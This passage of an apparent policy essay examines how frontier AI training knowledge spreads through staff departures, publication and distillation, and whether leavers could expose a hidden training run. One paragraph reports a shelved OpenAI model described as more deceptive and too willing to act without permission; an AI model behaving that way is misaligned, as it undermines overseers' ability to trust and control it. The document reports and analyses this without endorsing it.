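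Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by starting with people in America. They used a sample of 675 authors whose 2019 papers were accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

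Losing ten out of 100 in six years is about 1.7% a year. With a sample this small, the true six-year share could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. The study also classified employers by where they are headquartered, so it would count a researcher at an American company's Beijing office as having stayed. Even 18% over six years would be 3.3% a year, far below the 11% to 18% of staff who leave Anthropic or OpenAI each year by SignalFire's figures.

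In the 2019 sample, 27% of the researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China. If the same were true of a training staff of 300, it would include 81 such people. At the rates above, between one and two of them would move to a Chinese institution each year, while 32 to 54 people of all backgrounds would leave the company, most of them presumably for other American employers. Of the ten people who went to China in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, five became university professors, and only four founded companies or took senior jobs at large ones.

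These rates describe people who write academic papers, and Chinese companies may try harder to hire people with experience of frontier training. Yang was one of the ten who returned, so even a few returning researchers can have a large effect. But a frontier lab's training recipe is still most likely to spread to the other frontier labs in California.

### The flow towards the United States

Much more talent has moved the other way, to the United States. In the 2019 sample, 31% of the researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, calls this America's "capture effect" and argues that the country has gained a great deal from educating Chinese students. For example, the New York Times reported in November 2025 that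 all eleven researchers Mark Zuckerberg had introduced that June as part of Meta's superintelligence team were immigrants, and that seven came from China.

That flow may be weakening. The Paulson Institute, the think tank that compiled the 2019 sample, repeated its survey with authors from the 2022 conference. American institutions' share had fallen from 59% to 42%, while Chinese institutions' share had risen from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang think more Chinese researchers are choosing never to leave. If so, fewer people will carry knowledge between the two countries, and more Chinese labs will, like DeepSeek, have mostly staff trained in China.

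### Passports and travel

China also worries about researchers taking knowledge abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Soon after, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government confirmed them.

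Those reports are more than a year and a half old, so they are poor evidence of what DeepSeek does today. More recently, in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its acquisition by Meta. If China will do this over a start-up, it would presumably do it over a lab it considers strategic, but stopping two founders during a dispute is not a general ban on researchers' travel.

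Holding the passports of DeepSeek's staff could still protect information, even though the company publishes its weights and describes many of its methods. Its papers leave out a lot, including failed experiments, the company's plans and how it gets its chips. Because of export controls, an American official might be more interested in the chips than in the training methods.

Holding passports does not stop people from moving between labs in the same country. DeepSeek loses contributors at about the same rate as Anthropic loses staff, and those who leave can still take their knowledge to other Chinese labs. Travel limits make it harder for a foreign competitor to hire these people, or for a foreign inspector to interview them somewhere safe.

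American companies also restrict travel, though far less severely. According to Ding's indictment, Google asks employees to report when they work from abroad and automatically limits network access for anyone visiting China, North Korea or Iran. These limits protect files on the network but don't stop travellers from sharing what they remember.

### Screening staff by nationality

Some people in American security circles want labs to vet Chinese employees more strictly or keep them away from the most sensitive work. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and other companies had tightened their vetting because of the threat of Chinese espionage.

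A single person with the right access can copy a model's weights, so even a very low rate of theft could be disastrous. The security case therefore doesn't depend on most Chinese employees being disloyal. Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure an employee whose parents live in China, even if the employee doesn't want to help. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises the related danger that officials will refuse to let a researcher go home. China also pays people to bring knowledge back. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

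Turning these researchers away would hurt labs that cannot easily replace them. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes how much American technology companies still rely on engineers from China despite growing hostility towards them. In the example of a training staff of 300, excluding everyone with a Chinese first degree would remove 81 people to prevent one or two moves a year, nearly all of them lawful. American law also forbids most employers from discriminating by national origin.

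Suspicion does harm even when nobody loses a job. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Many prosecutions of Chinese academics in the preceding years had collapsed, and the Justice Department ended the programme behind them in 2022. Even in Ding's case, where the evidence of theft was strong, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Yao Shunyu (not the Tencent researcher of the same name) left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said one of the main reasons was Anthropic's description of China as an adversary.

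Ding's case supports nationality screening less than it seems to. To catch him, Google needed to notice that he was sending hundreds of PDFs to a personal account and that his badge was in California while his laptop was in China, not to know where he was born. Checks on behaviour would also catch an American selling files, or an engineer like Li on his way to a domestic rival. They would miss someone whom officials had pressured into describing a recipe from memory, because that leaves nothing in the logs. This is the best remaining argument for screening, but restricting each secret to a small team reduces the same risk without sorting staff by birthplace.

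Screening can also cause the loss it is supposed to prevent. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government took away his security clearance on suspicion of communism. Five years later it let him leave for China, where he helped develop the country's first satellite and intercontinental ballistic missile. In a 2023 message, one of Ding's employees compared their own situation to Qian's, but Ding laughed it off and asked to change the subject.

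## Reasoning models: a method that spread without poaching

Labs can also learn from a rival without hiring its staff. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and kept most of the training recipe secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good as o1 at mathematics, and published a working recipe. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying its models' outputs, not of hiring its researchers. If rivals can catch up that quickly without poaching, departing staff may matter much less than the competition to hire them suggests.

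### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one version. The model reads a problem and writes 16 attempts, each with a long chain of thought followed by an answer. Leaving aside a second reward for correct layout, an attempt earns 1 point if its answer matches the known one, or if its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. A formula then compares each attempt's reward, r, with those of the other attempts:

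A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the right attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

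DeepSeek trained its first version, R1-Zero, without showing it examples of how to reason. During training, its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and corrections. They were also hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek made R1 by starting from a few thousand readable examples and adding further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1.

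This formula would easily fit into Amodei's "few lines of code", but it needs a strong base model. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. R1's base model has 671 billion. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1's own training cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

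### What rivals could infer from the announcement

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the OpenAI post that introduced o1, named reinforcement learning as the method. Two graphs showed AIME scores rising steadily as OpenAI used more computation for training or let the model think for longer, so a rival could conclude that a large investment would pay off. OpenAI also printed o1-preview's chains of thought for several hard problems, which showed competitors what the training was supposed to produce.

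The new models were much better at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, but human raters did not prefer o1-preview on some writing tasks. A competent researcher could guess from these results that OpenAI had based the training reward on checkable problems.

OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training problems and the model's size. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary, and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason.

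Rivals had some warning before OpenAI announced o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 it reported that the project, which later became o1, had been renamed Strawberry.

### Who released what, and when

| Date | Organisation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek | Publishes the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1 |
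| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | Announces o1 and releases a preview |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek | Releases R1-lite-preview, a smaller reasoning model |
| November 2024 | Alibaba | Releases QwQ-32B-Preview |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | Releases R1, with its weights and recipe |
| 22 January 2025 | Moonshot | Posts its report on Kimi k1.5 |
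| 25 January 2025 | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Publishes a small-scale version of R1-Zero |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Releases Grok 3, with a reasoning mode |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model |

The day after R1 came out, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called it a true replication of o1. But *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that DeepSeek had shown a preview two months earlier, and Alibaba and Google had released reasoning models before DeepSeek published R1's recipe. Moonshot's report came two days after DeepSeek's. At least four companies therefore worked out a version of the method within about four months of o1's announcement. xAI and Anthropic had about a month to read DeepSeek's paper before releasing their models, which is probably too short for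 them to have depended on it.

Release dates are only a rough guide to what a lab knew, since a company can finish a model and hold it back, as Anthropic did with the first version of Claude.

### Hired staff, suppliers and conversation

OpenAI lists 21 "foundational contributors" to the research behind o1. Five of them (Trapit Bansal, Hyung Won Chung, Hongyu Ren, Jason Wei and Shengjia Zhao) joined Meta in mid-2025. By then, anyone could already download R1 and read how DeepSeek had trained it.

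An earlier hire is a better test. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had led the development of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, of which DeepSeek's algorithm is a simplified version. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. If hiring from the leader were the fastest way to catch up, Anthropic should have been among the first to follow, but it released its first reasoning model 165 days after o1's announcement and five weeks after R1. Anthropic may have had other priorities, or a better model that it had not released. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* points out that Anthropic's models were already writing some hidden thoughts before o1, though OpenAI took the idea much further.

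Hiring is an even weaker explanation for DeepSeek, most of whose authors with traceable careers have worked only in China.

Shared suppliers such as Scale AI could have spread the idea among American labs, since an order for thousands of mathematics problems with verified answers would have given a supplier a hint of the method. DeepSeek needed a supplier less because it took more than 7,000 programming problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, two public contest sites, and its mathematics problems included exam and competition questions.

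Researchers also talk to each other, sometimes in public. Three members of the o1 team discussed the model in a talk that OpenAI posted on 4 October 2024, and three others appeared on a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Private conversations leave no record, so outsiders can't rule them out. They are a better explanation for the spread of the general direction than for R1's details, because DeepSeek spent time on two approaches that it later abandoned. One was to reward each correct step of the reasoning, which OpenAI researchers had recommended in a 2023 paper. The other was tree search, which DeepMind had used for AlphaGo. Someone who knew o1's recipe could presumably have told DeepSeek whether either was worth trying. DeepSeek reported these failures itself, but it had little reason to invent them.

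### The distillation allegation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek used this method to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 800,000 samples produced with R1, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME. Using reinforcement learning on the same base model instead took far more computation and resulted in a score of 47.0%.

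Nine days after R1's release, Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI suggested the same, but AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that neither he nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence. The Information reported, secondhand, that OpenAI researchers believed some rivals were training on o1's chains of thought. OpenAI hid the raw chains, so a rival would have had to use summaries and final answers or find a way around the restriction.

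DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It says it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add those answers deliberately. That is plausible, because the web contained a lot of ChatGPT text by 2024, but outsiders can't check it without the training data.

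DeepSeek also ran an experiment to answer the charge. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was public. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. On the 2025 competition, which the base model could not have seen, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. This shows that the method works without help from o1. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, so the experiment doesn't show that R1 had no help.

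Other teams' results support DeepSeek's account. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the Hong Kong team started with a 7-billion-weight model and raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3% using only 8,000 problems. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, the best result from reinforcement learning on Alibaba's 32-billion-weight base was 60.4%, compared with DeepSeek's own 47.0%.

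Some of these gains may be illusory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved even when the rewards were random, while models from other developers did not. The likely reason is that Qwen2.5 had already seen some of the test problems. Both the Hong Kong result and the 60.4% came from Qwen2.5 models, so they are weaker evidence than they look.

Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples. But he said the recipe was probably good enough not to need them.

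The allegations became more specific in 2026. According to The News, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, and that accounts linked to them had disguised where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. Anthropic described similar campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab. Just Security reports that MiniMax's campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges, and that DeepSeek in effect used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning. In Senate testimony in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that companies had had mixed success in preventing misuse and had to weigh prevention against easy access for customers.

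If the 2026 accounts are accurate, DeepSeek has been willing to distil its competitors' models, which makes its earlier denial less credible. But those accounts aren't evidence about how it trained R1 in 2024. Distillation also doesn't explain why Google had a reasoning model in December 2024, unless Google was copying OpenAI too, which nobody has seriously suggested.

### Published papers and independent discovery

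Most of the techniques behind reasoning models were public before o1. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. DeepSeek published its algorithm in a paper on mathematics seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

After January 2025, the method spread mostly through publication. DeepSeek released R1's weights, its training recipe and an account of what had failed, which other labs usually learn only by hiring people who were there. The licence also let anyone train new models on R1's outputs. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

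The labs that succeeded before R1's release must have worked out much of the method themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot developed similar methods at nearly the same time. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot reported 77.5% on AIME and said its model matched o1. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains that both labs first trained on long worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also shown with R1-Zero that the examples were not essential.

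Six companies released reasoning models within six months of o1, which is hard to explain as independent discovery if the ingredients had been available for years. Better base models are part of the explanation, since DeepSeek's attempts with weaker ones had failed. The announcement of o1 probably explains the rest. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked and kept improving with more computation, other labs could justify spending heavily on it. They seem to have needed only that result from OpenAI, and they worked out the method from public research and their own experiments.

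A lab will find it hard to protect a discovery if departing staff can reveal that a method works, even when they don't remember the settings used. Someone who left OpenAI in early 2024, for example, could have told a new employer that reinforcement learning on checkable problems was working.

### How far followers lag today

The best available measure of the lag compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability.

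The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

The measured lag depends as much on the test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the real difference in ability. Even that figure leaves out the stronger models that leading labs have not released.

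### What a short lag says about leavers

A short lag limits how much one departing employee can help a rival. Suppose the rival would match a discovery L months after its announcement even without the hire. An employee who joins on the day of the announcement saves the rival at most L months, and one who must first wait w months saves it at most L − w. The lag between o1 and R1 was a little over four months, so an OpenAI engineer who had to wait three months could have saved DeepSeek at most about 40 days. After one of DeepMind's six-month waits, the engineer would have arrived too late to help with that discovery, but would still have brought useful skill.

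The limit is much looser for someone who leaves before the announcement, so a departing employee is most valuable while the discovery is still secret. Fourteen months passed between the first reports of Q* and the release of R1, and OpenAI must have known of the early results before the press did.

But leavers may also be the reason the lag is short. If ten people a year carried methods from the leading lab to its rivals, and the rivals were three months behind, an eleventh would add little, because the others would already have passed on most of what there is to know. If the leading lab could stop all ten, the lag might grow to a year. A three-month lag is therefore consistent with leavers having a large combined effect, even if losing one more person would barely change it.

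This explanation fits the labs in California better than the Chinese labs that make most of the best open models. Few people move from American frontier labs to Chinese ones, so publication, distillation and the Chinese labs' own research probably account for most of their progress.

### How to separate the explanations

If labs catch up by hiring the leader's former staff, those that do should catch up faster than similar labs that don't. The release dates of reasoning models suggest the opposite. Anthropic hired Schulman from OpenAI, but DeepSeek and Moonshot released reasoning models before Anthropic did, without a comparable hire. Meta recruited five of o1's main researchers and released its first reasoning model 19 months after o1. But Meta hired them because it was behind, so a simple comparison would make hiring look useless even if it helped.

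A fair test of whether departing staff spread methods needs departures unrelated to which lab is behind. Britain's planned reform of noncompetes could provide some. If DeepMind's staff become free to join rivals sooner, and those rivals then match Google's methods faster than they match OpenAI's, departing staff are the likely cause. If rivals catch up through distillation instead, their lag should grow when labs block suspicious accounts, and they should do worst at skills that the leader's products don't reveal.

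*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study by MIT researchers, measures how much private knowledge there is for departing staff to carry. The researchers analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, separating the effects of computing power, progress shared by the whole field, and advantages specific to one company. For the best models, computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Private techniques mattered more for small, cheap models. If that holds for today's frontier, a departing employee's knowledge of training methods is worth less to a rival than a larger data centre.

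The study's estimates are least precise for the labs that people most want to poach from. Its main estimate is that OpenAI gets about ten times as much from the same computation as a small developer does, but the margin of error runs from a disadvantage to an advantage of several hundred times. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, so Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outsiders' guesses. Their "secret sauce" also includes the benefit of training on a stronger model's outputs, so it doesn't separate this practice, called distillation, from private skill. They left out reasoning models and had no data on hiring. Adding the job histories that SignalFire and Zeki already collect would let researchers check whether a company's advantage shrinks after its staff leave for a competitor.

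## Leavers who speak out, and the chance of detecting a secret run

Former employees can also take what they know to the public or to an official. An inspector looking for a hidden training run would need to know little more than that it exists. Several people have left OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and criticised them openly. They talked mostly about risk and the companies' behaviour, and hardly at all about training methods. But facts about unreleased models have reached the press, partly through people who still worked at the labs.

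### What five former employees disclosed

| Person | Departure | Main subject | Training details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, fired April 2024 | Risk; conduct (weak security) | None known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, resigned April 2024 | Conduct (exit terms, safety staffing); risk | None known |
| Suchir Balaji | OpenAI, left August 2024 | Conduct (use of copyrighted text) | An outline of how OpenAI gathered data |
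| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, resigned September 2026 | Risk | None known |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, resignation public in October 2026 | Conduct (too little care) | None known |

Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed him and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, but the reporters could not establish what either had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had shared a safety brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay warning that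 labs guard their secrets badly. He said it drew on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip, so a rival would have found little in it to copy.

Kokotajlo resigned the same month because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. OpenAI's exit papers included a promise never to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement), and staff who refused to sign risked losing stock they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage of the dispute. Vox reported in May 2024 that the agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock, and the company released former staff from the promise. So the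 silence of people who left before then is poor evidence that they had nothing to report.

Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about the risks. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

Balaji came closest to disclosing training details. He had helped to collect and organise the internet text behind OpenAI's models, and in October 2024 he told The New York Times that using it this way broke copyright law. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered the allegation alongside the exit of Miles Brundage, who had led a policy team. Balaji also published an essay that used published research to make the legal argument. In November, shortly before his death, lawyers for The New York Times named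 him in a court filing as someone likely to hold relevant documents. An inspector could likewise use a former employee to find out which records to ask for.

Coxon drew by far the largest audience. His resignation post, in which he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he told Axios that in his four months at Anthropic he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried that it would under pressure. His disclosure was about what his colleagues believe, and two of them confirmed it while still working there. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, as writing "Jacob is correct here".

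Robinson had led OpenAI's transparency work and the writing of its safety reports. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company was not taking enough care as it hurried from one launch to the next, and that AI labs should copy the layered backups of nuclear power plants. The incidents he cited were already public. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is tightening security and working more with outside testers.

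In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter about values, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023. The biggest statement was a letter in July 2026 from more than 1,100 people at frontier companies, most of whom presumably still work there.

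People who leave over safety have good reason not to publish training recipes, because doing so would help other labs build the systems these leavers worry about and give their old employer grounds to sue. Telling an inspector that a run exists doesn't carry the same safety risk, so their discretion about methods doesn't mean they would keep quiet about a breach. The more serious problem is that the public critics came largely from safety and policy teams. Most leavers who would know about a hidden run, such as pre-training engineers and data-centre staff, have said nothing in public.

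### How facts about unreleased models reached the press

Many details of a model can become public before its release, as happened with OpenAI's Orion. In August 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI was developing Orion and using an early reasoning system to produce some of its training data. In October The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release the model by December, which Altman dismissed as fake news. In November The Information, citing employees who had used or tested Orion, reported that it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In December The Wall Street Journal reported that the project had involved at least two large training runs, and that about six months of training could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025.

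The press therefore knew of Orion's existence about six months before the public could use it, and knew roughly how good it was more than three months before. An inspector would want both facts. The detail about training data also revealed a small part of the recipe. Some of the sources were evidently current staff, since they had tested an unreleased model, but others were anonymous and could have been leavers, investors or suppliers.

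A more detailed leak concerned GPT-4. In July 2023, four months after the model's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were its size (about 1.8 trillion weights), its architecture, the amount of training data and the number of chips. OpenAI never confirmed the figures, and SemiAnalysis did not name its sources. If the figures were right, somebody had passed on most of the facts about the run and much of the training recipe.

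The story about GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is weaker evidence about leaks, because OpenAI cooperated with it. The only named source was a current executive, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and too willing to act without permission. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the company confirmed the decision after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, so somebody may have tipped off the newspaper. The story revealed a cancelled launch and some test results, but nothing about training.

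Orion was also easier to discover than a hidden run would be. OpenAI meant to sell it, so many employees tried it, and its staff had no reason to think talking about it would expose a crime. A lab hiding a run would let far fewer people use the model and would probably warn them much more sternly.

### Why most leavers keep quiet

Nearly everyone who joins a frontier lab signs a confidentiality agreement that still binds them after they leave. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality terms stopped them from voicing concerns. A month later The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting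 to the authorities. People whom OpenAI released from non-disparagement terms can criticise the company but still may not reveal its secrets.

Money also discourages people from speaking out. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns stock in OpenAI, where he worked before. Very few people would give up so much. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) lists favourable vesting schedules among top researchers' perks. These schedules free people sooner from the threat of losing stock, but someone who owns a lot of a company's shares still loses money if a scandal lowers the price.

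Private companies have more leverage over former staff because they control who may sell shares. Anthropic is now listed, so its leavers only have to wait for any restrictions on selling to expire. They can then sell their shares and say what they like, within their confidentiality terms.

Loyalty probably matters as much as money. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, even while he criticised the company. Someone who reports a hidden run may get friends taken to court. Leavers also expect to work in the same small industry again, and other labs may not want to hire a person who went to the authorities.

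OpenAI gave staff a further reason for caution on 1 October 2026, when it dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. All three had posted about AI risk in the preceding weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a September post in which Korbak was pleased to be allowed to criticise the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

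The three dismissed employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, which OpenAI disputes, according to Huo (2026) in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. They also argued that the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. What they shared remains unclear, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But staff thinking of passing information to an outside evaluator, the nearest thing frontier labs have to an inspector, now know that OpenAI will investigate and may dismiss them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

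### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It bars a company from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

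The law's weak point is its definition of a covered employee, which includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow wording to late amendments. Robinson's job would probably have qualified, but an engineer who keeps a pre-training run going or an outside contractor who installs the chips probably would not be covered, though both are more likely to know that a secret run exists. The law also doesn't clearly protect people who have already left.

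Older whistleblower laws would fill part of the gap. California's general statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. Sayidali and colleagues point out that such laws did little for the people behind the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared weren't illegal. If a country made an agreement on training runs part of its own law, a hidden run would be illegal, and an ordinary engineer who reported it could rely on these laws for protection.

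The Defend Trade Secrets Act also has an exception for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A former OpenAI engineer could give a federal agency the location and size of an illegal run without liability under the Act. The exception does not cover journalists, and it does not mention inspectors from an international body. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticises American law for this kind of distinction, which makes the same warning protected or punishable depending on who hears it.

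Legal protection may not reassure someone who depends on their salary. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Anonymous reporting avoids this problem if the employer can't identify the person. In September 2026 New York's attorney general invited AI workers to use a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). But if only a dozen people knew the reported fact, their employer can work out who reported it.

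### The chance that at least one leaver reports

Suppose L people leave a training staff, and each reports the hidden run with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a given person keeps quiet is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^L. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

The table uses the numbers of leavers estimated earlier from SignalFire's retention figures for an illustrative staff of 300.

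| Leavers | Lab's rate and period | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Anthropic, 6 months | 2% | 15% | 56% |
| 29 | OpenAI, 6 months | 3% | 25% | 77% |
| 46 | Anthropic, 18 months | 4% | 37% | 91% |
| 78 | OpenAI, 18 months | 8% | 54% | 98% |

The result depends far more on p than on which lab is training the model. Nobody knows p, and the public record gives only a rough idea of it. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023. If it roughly doubled in size each year and lost 18% of its staff annually, about 600 people left in 2024 and 2025. At least a dozen former employees criticised it publicly in that time, including twelve who signed a single court brief against its restructuring. That would be about 2% of leavers, though some of the critics had left before 2024. If Balaji was the only one to say anything about training, the share who spoke about training is below 0.2%.

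Neither figure is the p in the formula, because none of these people is known to have had a hidden, illegal run to report, and the public record does not include confidential tips. If staff believed in an agreement, a clear breach might raise p well above 2%. But p could be close to zero in a country that punishes leakers harshly, or where employers hold researchers' passports, as DeepSeek's parent company reportedly did. An agreement that relied on leavers would therefore detect breaches much more reliably in California than in China.

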